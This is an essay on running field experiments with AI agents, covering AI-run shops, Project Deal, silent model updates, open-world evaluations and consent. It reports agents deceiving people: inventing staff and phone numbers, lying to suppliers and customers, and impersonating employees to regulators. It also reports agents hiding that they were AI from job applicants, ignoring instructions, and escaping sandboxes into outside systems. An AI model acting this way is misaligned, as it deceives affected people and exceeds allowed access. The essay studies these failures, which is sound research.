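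Anthropic and Andon Labs add a reason why people had this effect. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model may try to satisfy a customer's request for a discount when it should protect its profit. The August 2025 report supports this with several cases of agents inventing things to please whoever was asking. One made up a pricing department and named its four members.

By June 2026, Petersson was instead emphasising how complex the business was. The vending machine was going well, but the shop and the café were harder because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. A coffee maker also has no interface that an agent can operate. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs gives a third explanation for the café's strange orders, which is that the agent forgets an old order once it no longer fits into the model's input.

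These explanations are compatible, but they imply different remedies. The agent needs to refuse more often if pressure from customers causes the losses, and it needs better records if forgotten orders cause them. A simulation with long enough runs could reveal the forgotten orders without any human customers.

### Does the comparison support it?

The early comparison between simulation and office changed almost everything at once.

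| Feature | Original simulation | First office shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Customers | Simulated | Anthropic employees, who could argue with the agent on Slack |
| Goods | Ordinary vending machine stock | Snacks, plus almost anything employees asked for |
| Suppliers | Simulated | Andon Labs staff playing a wholesaler |
| Physical work | Commands | People, for an hourly fee |
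| Trials | Repeated runs | One shop |

PYMNTS does not report a simulation score for Sonnet 3.7, which is the most important number for the comparison. Sonnet 3.7 was a newer model, so one might expect it to do better, but that is a guess.

Some failures also occurred in both settings. In one simulated run, Claude wrongly believed that its deliveries had arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime, though no human customer had pressed it to. Claudius broke down in a similar way when it spent two days claiming to be a person wearing a blazer, so we can't attribute such failures to the real-world setting alone.

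The two phases of Project Vend provide better evidence, because the San Francisco office and most of its customers stayed the same while the model, instructions and tools improved. The shop went from losing money to making it, so human customers alone were not enough to make an agent fail. We don't know how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the checking procedure, because Anthropic kept changing the system throughout and its employees were also pushing less hard for discounts.

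The newsroom trial used the same set-ups with different customers. Reporters emptied the machine, which suggests that hostile customers matter a great deal. But the reporters had an incentive to do so, since giving away a PlayStation makes a better story than selling crisps at a small profit. The office trials had a milder form of this problem. Andon Labs reports that people tried to fool the agents several times a day at every location, and accepts that this may "sacrifice some realism".

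Later agents seem harder to fool. About 25 *Fortune* journalists tested one called Vendo in 2026 by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected an order backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But it struggled because of the number of requests. It lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and rushed to order everything the night before the event. A simulation could test for these failures by sending the agent a hundred requests at once.

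The shop and the café failed in yet another way, with too few customers rather than customers who argue. In the simulation, people come to the machine and buy according to price, season and weather, so an agent can succeed by buying stock cheaply and setting sensible prices, without having to draw anyone in from the street. This difference between the settings has little to do with anyone behaving strangely.

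Even here, we can't judge from the losses how well the agents managed. Many shops lose money in their first months, and nobody opened a similar boutique nearby under a human manager for comparison. The owner's aims are also unusual. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing Andon Labs. If that is even partly true, the company may keep the shop open when no ordinary owner would.

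The misconduct also differs between the two settings. Simulated shopkeepers lied to suppliers to increase their profit, while the office agents of 2025 lied to customers to please them, often at the expense of profit. The reports of greed are mostly about models from 2026, and the office report is about older ones such as Claude Sonnet 4, so the difference could come entirely from how developers trained the newer models rather than from the setting.

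Agents can run a small office shop at a profit, given good procedures and people to do the physical work and help when things go wrong. A high score in the simulation is not good evidence that an agent can run a shop on a street. The studies don't estimate how much profit an agent loses by moving from the simulation to such a shop, because no published comparison tests the same model, scaffold and instructions in both.

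### An experiment that would isolate the setting

Measuring a wedge requires a treatment. Anthropic's checking procedure would be a good one because it is easy to switch on and off and seems to have mattered.

Suppose a researcher places 40 vending machines in the offices of ordinary companies and builds a simulated copy of each, with the same starting stock, supplier prices and time of year. The same version of a model runs all the real and simulated machines, with the same instructions, tools and rules for human approval. The researcher randomly chooses 20 of the real machines to use the checking procedure and runs every simulated copy both with and without it. In a third group of runs, the shop is still simulated but paid participants send the messages. The weekly profits might look like this.

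| Customers | Without the procedure | With the procedure | Effect of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | $80 | $100 | +$20 |
| Paid participants, simulated shop | $10 | $65 | +$55 |
| Office workers, real machine | −$30 | $40 | +$70 |

In this invented example, the simulation greatly overstates the agent's profits but understates the value of the procedure, because simulated customers rarely tempt the agent into a careless quote. The first effect is $50 a week smaller than the last (20 − 70 = −$50). Adding people who can argue accounts for $35 of this gap, and the real machine, with its real customers and money, accounts for the other $15. The split is approximate because paid participants know about the study and have agreed to join it.

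The agent might still suspect a test more often in the simulation, so the researcher should check both sets of logs for signs of suspicion. The researcher should also avoid simulations from published papers that the model may have been trained on.

Another change would test Petersson's original explanation. In half of the offices, chosen at random within each treatment group, the researcher could offer a prize to anyone who talks the agent into a bad deal. If the agent loses money only in those offices, the early losses probably came from customers who were trying to break it. If it loses just as much in the other offices, ordinary customers are enough to cause the losses.

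## What live settings cost in causal inference

The experiment with 40 vending machines would use random assignment, but that alone wouldn't make its results trustworthy. Workers in neighbouring offices might buy from whichever machine was cheaper, a manager might overrule an agent, the provider might change the model in the third week, or a machine might lose its sales records. List gives four conditions for an experiment to produce an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect, which is one that would be right on average over many repetitions.

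- **No interference, and one version of the treatment.** A unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment, not on who else was treated, and the treatment is the same for everyone who gets it. Statisticians call this pair the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA.
- **Random assignment.** Who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare with or without it.
- **Compliance.** Every unit receives the treatment that the researcher assigned to it.
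- **Observed outcomes.** The researcher measures every unit's outcome, and units don't drop out of the data for reasons connected to the treatment.

A laboratory researcher can enforce all four conditions. Subjects sit in separate cubicles, can do little besides the assigned task, and rarely leave halfway through. In a natural field experiment, the researcher controls only the random assignment and, in List's phrase, inherits the other three conditions from the market. Workers may swap their assigned shifts, customers may never open a letter, and a shop's till may fail to apply the new price. List assumes all four conditions in showing that a natural field experiment has no wedges, so a live experiment without wedges can still give the wrong answer if one of the conditions fails.

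For AI agents, the division looks like this.

| Condition | What a researcher can do in a sandbox | What can go wrong in a live setting |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | Give each run its own copy of the market | Agents compete for the same goods |
| One version | Download a model and leave it unchanged | The provider updates the model or its instructions |
| Random assignment | Assign runs at random | There may be only one shop or one agent to assign |
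| Compliance | Keep people out of the run | People rescue or overrule the agent |
| Observed outcomes | Log every step | Logs go missing, or a deal continues by telephone |

A sandbox does not automatically remove threats to causal inference. Agents in a simulated market can take trades from one another, and a provider's updates can change the hosted model that a sandbox uses. Zhu and Chang's hotel simulation introduced new rules together with a new offer form, so the treatment was not the one they meant to test.

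### When agents share a market

Suppose ten collectors send agents to a market with 20 cards, all of which will sell. Five agents run on a fast model and buy 12 cards, or 2.4 each. The other five run on a slow model and buy 8, or 1.6 each. The gap of 0.8 cards is real, and it matters to a collector choosing an agent while half the market is slow. But if all ten agents ran on the same model, they would buy two cards each whether it was fast or slow, so upgrading everyone from the slow model to the fast one would have no effect on how many cards they buy.

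Interference occurs when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, measured how much it matters on Airbnb. They raised the fee guests paid to stay with long-standing hosts in one group and lowered it in the other. When they assigned individual listings at random, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.207 per listing (in units that Airbnb rescaled to hide its raw figures). However, some guests who avoided an expensive listing booked a cheaper one nearby, which widened the difference between the groups. If every fee had gone up, those guests would have had fewer cheap alternatives.

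To measure how much interference inflated the estimate, Holtz and colleagues grouped listings that people tended to view in the same search. In a random quarter of these clusters, they assigned each listing's fee separately, and in the rest they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee. When close competitors have the same fee, less of the measured effect comes from guests switching between them. Comparing the two methods, they estimated that interference accounted for 32.6 percent of the original figure. They treat this as a lower bound because some guests still move between clusters. Earlier research on online markets had found overstatements of up to 100 percent.

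Cluster assignment makes the estimate less precise because units in the same cluster, like repeated runs of one model, are not independent observations. It also requires knowing who competes with whom. Holtz and colleagues had Airbnb's search records, but a researcher who releases buying agents on somebody else's marketplace probably won't have comparable data.

Interference can also occur within a small group. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people in 81 groups played a bargaining game with an AI that could advise them, coach them or negotiate for them. One player's access to an AI negotiator changed which deals were open to the others, so the estimated benefit of using one combines a player's own gain with the effects of the other players' AIs. The players also tried all three kinds of help in turn, and those who had the coach early may have trusted the later kinds differently. When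 the subjects are agents, researchers can prevent this carryover by erasing their memory between rounds, but an agent that normally remembers past deals would then differ from the deployed version.

### Silent updates

A treatment such as "use model X" has one version only if X stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that affects users without matching public disclosure. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only five document how to request a fixed version, and only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. The model behind the name "deepseek-chat", for example, has changed several times since the name became available in May 2024. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to check that the model they are using is the one described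 in the company's safety evaluations.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect such changes. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words or word fragments. These probabilities fluctuate a little, but a lasting shift suggests something has changed. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models.

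Some of those may have been hardware or software changes that make no practical difference to an agent. But a researcher can run this check throughout a live study for about 14 cents a year per model. It works only when the provider reveals the probabilities, as providers did for 23 percent of the hosted models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway.

An agent can change during a study even if its model version stays the same, because its scaffold can change. Anthropic describes three changes that affected its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026. On April 16, it added an instruction to be less wordy, which it removed four days later because, together with other changes to the prompt, it had made the agent's code worse. Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and the company's own tests did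 not reproduce the problems at first. An outside researcher would have had little chance of working out what had happened, since even the developer could not easily do so.

Running treated and untreated agents at the same time protects the comparison only if an update affects both equally. An update may affect them differently when the treatment is the model itself. One of the Claude Code problems, which Anthropic fixed on April 10, affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anyone who compared one of these models with an unaffected model in the preceding weeks would have measured the fault as well as the difference between the models.

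### Rescues, missing records and a changing internet

People who depend on an agent's work will step in when it goes wrong, which breaks compliance with the assigned treatment. Suppose a company randomly assigns 100 of its 200 sales agents to write to customers without a person checking the messages, but managers continue to check the 40 that worry them most. If the company compares the remaining 60 with the 100 agents assigned to be checked, it leaves out those 40, and the unchecked agents look better than they should.

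The usual remedy, which economists call an intention-to-treat analysis, is to compare the agents by their original assignment, whatever happened afterwards. If the assignment raised the rate of false statements by 3 percentage points, that is the effect of telling managers to stop checking. Only 60 of the 100 agents in the group actually went unchecked. If the assignment made no difference to the other 40, removing the checks raised the rate among those 60 by 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5 percentage points.

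When subjects can ignore a treatment, researchers answer a narrower question, and it is harder to answer precisely. Holtz and colleagues had this problem in a second experiment, which changed the prices that Airbnb suggested to hosts, who were free to ignore them. Interference seemed to account for 54 percent of the effect, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true share could have been zero.

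Missing outcomes can be just as damaging. Suppose a company randomly assigns 200 requests to an agent, half with a checking procedure and half without. Without it, the agent completes 60 of 100 requests. With it, the agent completes 56 of the 80 requests that have a record. The other 20 records are missing because the procedure slowed the agent, which ran past a time limit and lost its log. The recorded success rates, 60 and 70 percent, suggest that the procedure helped by 10 points. But if all the missing requests failed, the rate with the procedure was 56 percent, a drop of 4 points. If they all succeeded, it was 76 percent, a gain of 16 points. The company can report this range, or it can recover the logs to find out how many of the missing requests succeeded.

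Even a complete list of final results can leave out what happened. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that errors and ambiguities in the tasks caused a standard pass-rate measure to understate the capability of leading agents by 50 percent. The measure also did not show failures that could be catastrophic in real use.

The internet also changes, so an agent may find a solution online that wasn't there a year earlier, which can look like greater skill (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*). Running both groups in an experiment during the same week largely solves this, since they search the same internet. It doesn't help when comparing this year's agent with last year's, because the year wasn't assigned at random.

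### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a rare study that combines random assignment with people's actual belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's San Francisco employees let Claude agents trade for them in a week-long market. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and the answers became their agent's instructions. Each employee had a $100 budget, paid out afterwards as a gift card adjusted for their purchases and sales. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could intervene.

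Four copies of the market ran in parallel, with the same people and the same belongings.

| Market | Model behind each agent | Could employees watch? | Did goods change hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | No |

The employees answered a survey about their deals in all four markets before they learned that A was the real one. In market A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which somebody bought a snowboard identical to the one they already owned.

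| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item, as seller | $2.68 more |
| Price paid for the same item, as buyer | $2.45 less |
| Fairness rating of deals, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

To estimate the effect on deals, Anthropic compared each person's results in markets B and C. Someone who had Opus in one and Haiku in the other can be compared with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some people had better things to sell. To estimate the effect on prices, Anthropic compared sales of the same item across all four markets. The price differences are large relative to the median price of $12. For example, a Haiku agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $35, and an Opus agent sold the same ruby for $65.

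Random assignment and compliance are strong here, because a coin flip chose the model and employees couldn't overrule their agents. The price estimates are weaker than the estimate for the number of deals, because everyone has a deal count, even if it is zero, but only items that sold have a price. Anthropic warns that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the price figures may overstate what those agents gained by bargaining.

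Interference is the biggest problem. There was only one ruby, so once an agent bought it, no other agent could. Some of the 2.07 extra deals may be trades that Haiku agents would have made if no Opus agent had been there, as with the fast and slow card buyers. The rest may be trades that nobody would otherwise have found, which would be a gain for the whole market. We can't tell from the study how many of the extra deals were of each kind.

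The price rises by $2.68 when a seller switches from Haiku to Opus, and falls by $2.45 when the buyer then switches too. If the two effects simply add up, upgrading both sides raises the price by only about 23 cents, which suggests that Opus mostly moves money from people who don't have the model to people who do. To measure the effect of giving everyone Opus, Anthropic would need to assign whole markets to one model or the other, as Holtz and colleagues did with clusters of listings. It ran two markets with only Opus and none with only Haiku, and would need far more than two of each.

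Another limitation is that participants exchanged no goods in the two randomised markets. This probably had little effect on the bargaining, because the employees gave their instructions before the markets opened, expecting the trades to take place, and didn't know which market was real. But the comparison leaves out anything that happens after a deal is agreed. Buyers couldn't discover that a bicycle was worse than described, and sellers couldn't refuse to hand over something that had sold for too little. The number of deals also doesn't measure their quality, since one participant ended up with two snowboards.

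The finding about fairness has received a lot of attention because it suggests that people with worse agents don't notice. Anthropic reports that 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred what they got with Opus. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 40 to 80 percent. Only 52 of the 69 employees finished the survey. The fairness scale is also awkward because it runs from unfair to one party, through fair, to unfair to the other. If its two ends stand for the buyer and the seller, an agent that overcharged as a seller and underpaid as a buyer could still average about 4, the midpoint. The survey is consistent with people not noticing, but it is too small to establish this.

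Anthropic randomly assigned only the choice of model. It also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference, but the employees chose those instructions themselves. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, mostly because their asking prices were about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment is sensible, but aggressive people may differ from others in ways nobody recorded, so this result deserves less confidence than the comparison of models.

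The study needs a separate classification for the agents and the employees.

| Party | Subjects | Environment and stakes | Awareness | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Two Claude models in a scaffold built for the project | Real belongings and owners' wishes, but in B and C the deals had no effect | Not established | Framed in market A, between laboratory and framed in B and C |
| Employees | Volunteers from an AI company | Their own belongings, with a budget from the company | Knew about the project, but not about the two models | Framed, but with a convenient pool |

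The employees had agreed to take part, so none of the markets is a natural field experiment for them. But they did not know about the treatment, so they could not judge a deal by the model's name. A researcher can hide the treatment even when participants know they are in a study.

### Open-world evaluations

Most of the studies of AI-run shops were open-world evaluations and had no treatment to assign. Kapoor and colleagues, who introduced the term, propose five dimensions for recognising such evaluations, but no single dimension is decisive. For example, they count an agent's long attempt to play Pokémon as an open-world evaluation, although it took place in a sandbox.

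For their own first case, they asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a widely available scaffold, and had its own computer, email account and Apple developer account.

| Dimension | Question | App Store task |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Does the agent deal with live users, services or platforms? | Yes, including Apple's review process |
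| Complexity and duration | Would the task take a person days or weeks, over many connected steps? | The app was simple, but submission and review took ten days |
| Number of tasks | Are there few enough to study closely? | One |
| Human intervention | May people help with obstacles that aren't part of the test? | Yes |
| Method | Do researchers rely mainly on reading logs? | Yes, though success meant getting the app published |

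The agent needed about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and submission and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Kapoor and colleagues had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty, so the bill partly reflects their choice. Partway through, the agent began handing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

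People intervened five times. Four interventions resulted from Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had forgotten where to find login details it already had. The logs also showed that the agent invented a telephone number for Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction, which the successful outcome alone would not have revealed. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and the pictures in its listing had visible formatting errors.

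Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was in an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They argue that knowing about the evaluation matters less in a test of ability, since an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can. This argument is convincing for the main result but not for the telephone number, which they suspect the agent may have made up to avoid asking for help.

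They also acknowledge the method's weaknesses. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, and two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, so the method can't rank models. A success under favourable conditions doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. Judging the work takes time and experts, and even careful readers may miss something in logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Help from people makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved alone. To address some of these problems, they ask researchers to record every intervention, rehearse the set-up beforehand, report the cost and publish the logs so that others can check the interpretation. Researchers could also state in advance which interventions they will allow, much as in preregistration, but they would still lack a comparison group.

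### What one run can establish

The App Store task is not an experiment in List's sense, because Kapoor and colleagues assigned no treatment. They ran one agent, with Opus 4.6, OpenClaw, the warning about requests for help and the frequent checks, and did not compare it with an agent that lacked any of these. The four conditions for a fair comparison therefore don't apply. A more natural setting would not have changed this.

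We can't tell, for example, whether a different scaffold would have kept track of the login details, or whether the warning caused the invented number. To test the warning's effect, a researcher could run the task 40 times, include the warning in a random half of the runs, and count the invented entries in each group. These runs could end with a copy of Apple's form and, like the two rehearsals for the App Store task, stop before submission.

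A single successful run can still disprove the claim that agents cannot do a task at all. It is also some evidence against a very low success rate, because an agent with a rate below 5 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding on its only attempt. That inference fails if several teams try and only the successful one publishes. With ten attempts, an agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Researchers should therefore report how many full attempts they made.

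One run can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure. An experiment on app submissions might have recorded only whether Apple approved the app, and missed the made-up telephone numbers. A researcher who has read the log knows to count them. Kapoor and colleagues also needed no control group to conclude that if one agent can get an app approved for $25 plus the cost of waiting, others can do it in bulk. They therefore warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

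Members of the same team later made a loose comparison between agents and human researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished research papers, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The team's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. The original papers give the graders a standard, but they are not a control group, because the human researchers had different amounts of time, different tools and different instructions, and nobody randomly assigned the questions to humans or agents.

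## People who did not agree to take part

A researcher who releases an agent into a live setting also affects everyone the agent contacts. A supplier might spend an hour correcting an agent's order without learning that the order came from a research project. If the researcher then analyses the supplier's response, the supplier has become a research subject without agreeing to it.

### Emails, job interviews and an online debate

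People inside the AI-run shops can usually find out that an AI is in charge. According to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026), customers who notice the café's concept get a greeting that tells them an AI runs it. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows a screen on the San Francisco shop's counter with Luna's name and the model it runs on. Customers who dislike this can leave, but people whom the agents email or telephone have less choice.

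The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected to the Stockholm café on behalf of people who had not agreed to take part. When Mona made a mistake in an order, it often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Mona also applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. Willison considers it unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people", and wants a person to check any outgoing action that affects others.

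Some commenters on the technology forum Hacker News disagreed. They argued that suppliers can charge for late changes or drop a bad customer, and that small businesses often have to correct their applications too. Others replied that the police can't drop an applicant, and that when a careless person applies, both sides at least have to put in some effort. The point about effort is a good one, because people who write careless applications spend their own time on them, which limits how many they send, while an agent can write hundreds at very little cost.

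AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives AI agents their own computers and email accounts and has them pursue open-ended goals. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reports that its Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or inventions, and the agents had also made up most of the addresses. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 found an address for Rob Pike, who co-created the Go programming language, in public code records and sent him an effusive letter of thanks, which made him furious.

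The project's co-creator Adam Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently and needed accounts to attempt real tasks such as organising an event. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted little time, but told the agents to stop sending unsolicited ones and accepted that this instruction should probably have come sooner. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents Unsolicited Act of Kindness* reports that Binksmith also said it was valuable to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

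In San Francisco, the people affected were job applicants. Luna advertised jobs and held telephone interviews but did not tell applicants that it was an AI, according to AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna*. A summary of the company's own account, daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, adds that Luna withheld this when it judged that disclosure would make hiring harder. Luna therefore decided what to disclose, which a researcher would normally do.

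These studies were all about the agents, but a University of Zurich study that came to light in April 2025 was about the people. The researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault.

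In a draft of the findings described by iAfrica, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often users marked their view as changed. No user suggested that an AI had written the AI comments. The researchers had also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent. For the users, who were debating on the forum as usual, the study was close to a natural field experiment.

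### List's case for experiments without consent

In the 2026 paper, List reports that the most common objection to natural field experiments is that they study people without their knowledge or consent. The reply has three premises.

Companies, charities and governments already try untested prices and rules on millions of people without asking them, and often without measuring the result. An experiment gives people much the same experience but also produces evidence. List therefore compares an experiment with an untested change rather than with no change.

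This premise fits a company that compares two versions of a sales agent it already uses, because its customers would meet one of them anyway. It fits the café less well, because nobody would have sent the police that sketch if Andon Labs hadn't opened a café for research. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company's founders answer that this future is coming regardless. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told reporters, in AP's *The barista is human* (2026), that the experiment is meant to reveal the ethical questions raised when an AI employs people. These are reasons to do the research early, but they don't show that these suppliers would otherwise have received the same emails.

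The Zurich researchers gave a similar defence. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, they wanted to explore the threats posed by persuasive AI and believed the benefits outweighed the risks. But they later decided not to publish their results, and so gave up much of the benefit.

If people act differently when they know they are in a study, requiring that they be told can produce misleading results, and then bad policies that affect far more people than the study did. However, List accepts that an experiment with consent is ethically better when awareness and self-selection would not change the answer.

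That limit matters more when an agent is the subject, because telling a supplier about the study doesn't tell the agent. The supplier's knowledge can still affect the agent indirectly, as it did when reporters set out to empty the newsroom vending machine. A researcher can measure this effect by telling a random half of the suppliers and comparing the agent's errors in the two groups. If there is little difference, telling all of them is the better choice by List's own standard.

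The Zurich researchers had a stronger case that telling people about the experiment would have spoiled it, since people may judge an argument differently if they know an AI wrote it. But they could still have recruited volunteers and told them that some details would be withheld until the end. According to the Belmont Report, the 1979 document that forms the basis of US research ethics, this kind of partial disclosure is often sufficient.

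**The rules allow it.** The Belmont Report accepts incomplete disclosure if it is truly necessary, if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and if there is an adequate plan to debrief people, where appropriate, and to give them the results. The Common Rule, the US regulation that puts these principles into practice, lets an institutional review board waive consent. Such a board is a committee that examines research on people before it begins. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* sets out four conditions:

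1. Taking part exposes people to minimal risk at most.
2. Going without consent does not harm their rights or welfare.
3. Having to ask for consent would make the study impracticable.
4. People learn more about the study afterwards, where that is appropriate.

The 2018 revision added a fifth condition, which requires a good reason for using private information that identifies people. List discusses only the first four and argues that natural field experiments in working markets generally meet them. US review boards have approved hundreds of these experiments over three decades.

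### Do these rules cover agent studies?

The Common Rule applies to research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. It usually doesn't cover a company that pays for its own café or a Swiss university without US federal funding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* reports that the University of Zurich's own ethics committee reviewed the experiment, called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes that were not legally binding. The university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

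Even when a study falls under the rule, the rule may not cover the people an agent bothers. The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information, for example through intervention or interaction. If a researcher studies only Mona's mistakes, the information is arguably about Mona, and the suppliers who receive the emails are not subjects. They become subjects if the researcher also analyses their replies, though the emails take up the same amount of their time in both cases. The Reddit users clearly fit the definition, because the researchers changed what the users read and analysed how they responded.

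### Minimal risk when nobody can foresee the agent's actions

Under the regulation, risk is minimal if the harm or discomfort "anticipated in the research" is no more likely or severe than in daily life. List argues that the design of natural field experiments ensures they meet this standard, because it leaves people's ordinary environment intact. This is plausible when the researcher has chosen every part of the treatment. For example, a shop that raises a price by 5 percent knows what its customers will face.

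A researcher who releases an agent doesn't choose what it will do. In its first two weeks, the café's agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A standard that covered only the harms a researcher had thought of would be easier to meet for someone who thought less carefully. A more sensible standard would cover the harms the agent could cause with its tools. An agent that can send email to anyone can impersonate somebody, but one that can only choose among ten approved messages probably can't.

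Testing in a sandbox gives only limited reassurance. If an agent sends 300 messages to simulated suppliers and none is harmful, the true rate of harmful messages could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A live study that sends 2,000 messages could then include about 20 harmful ones. This calculation assumes that real suppliers give the agent no new reasons to misbehave, and that each message's chance of being harmful is independent of the others.

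Whether 20 harmful messages are acceptable depends on what they contain. Suppliers routinely deal with confused orders, but an employee may have to explain an impersonation to the authorities. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at KTH in Stockholm, asked AP who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. A review board would need an answer before judging whether people had adequate protection.

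The conditions give different results for the four cases, even where the regulation does not apply.

| Condition | Café's suppliers and the police | AI Village's recipients | Job applicants | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Probably for a confused order, but not for impersonation | Probably | Doubtful, with a job at stake | Doubtful, given the false identities |
| Rights and welfare | Some lost time | Lost time and annoyance | No chance to refuse an interview by an AI | No chance to refuse a debate with one |
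| Impracticable without a waiver | Not shown | No, the agents could have written to volunteers | Not shown | Partly, since volunteers may respond differently |
| Information afterwards | Not established | The emails named the project | The company published an account | Moderators told the community |

The Reddit study does best on the third condition and badly on the first, while AI Village does the reverse. So neither a good scientific reason for secrecy nor harmlessness is enough on its own to justify a waiver.

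### When an agent leaves the sandbox

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. These were laboratory studies that became field events by accident. The other organisations had not agreed to take part, and an ordinary ethics review might never have considered them, because the researchers did not expect the tests to affect anyone outside.

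In List's terms, part of the environment had changed from constructed to natural without the researcher's knowledge. Averaging such a run with the others would mix two settings, so the researcher should report it separately. The researcher should also tell the affected organisation quickly, since it may have to repair its systems. Before testing dangerous abilities, the researcher should ask both what the agent is supposed to reach and what it could reach if the sandbox failed.

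### Four remedies and their effects

Having a person approve outgoing messages shifts the burden from strangers to the researcher. If each message takes a minute to check, 2,000 messages take about 33 hours. The subject is then the agent together with its reviewer, which makes the experiment less natural unless the deployed agent normally has one. The researcher can still record every draft, including blocked ones, to measure how often the agent makes false statements, but can't observe how the supplier would have replied to a blocked message or what the agent would have done next.

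Andon Labs has people check some of Luna's decisions, including the dismissal that Pandey describes. The company also guarantees the shop workers' pay, according to Fortune (2026). These measures protect employees but do little for a supplier or a police officer. AI Village gave its agents an instruction instead of assigning a person to review their actions. Willison first thought that disabling the agents' email accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with an unrestricted browser could open another. Human approval has the same weakness unless it covers every outgoing channel.

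Disclosure can mean saying that the sender is an AI or saying that there is a study. Pike did not welcome the letter he received, even though it named its model and carried a notice about AI. Disclosure in a message tells people what they are dealing with, but by then they have already spent time reading it. It is more useful before a job interview, when an applicant can still decline. The scaffold should add the notice automatically, because Luna's behaviour shows that an agent may leave it out. If the agent can't see the notice, it also stays unaware of the study, at least until somebody mentions the notice in a reply.

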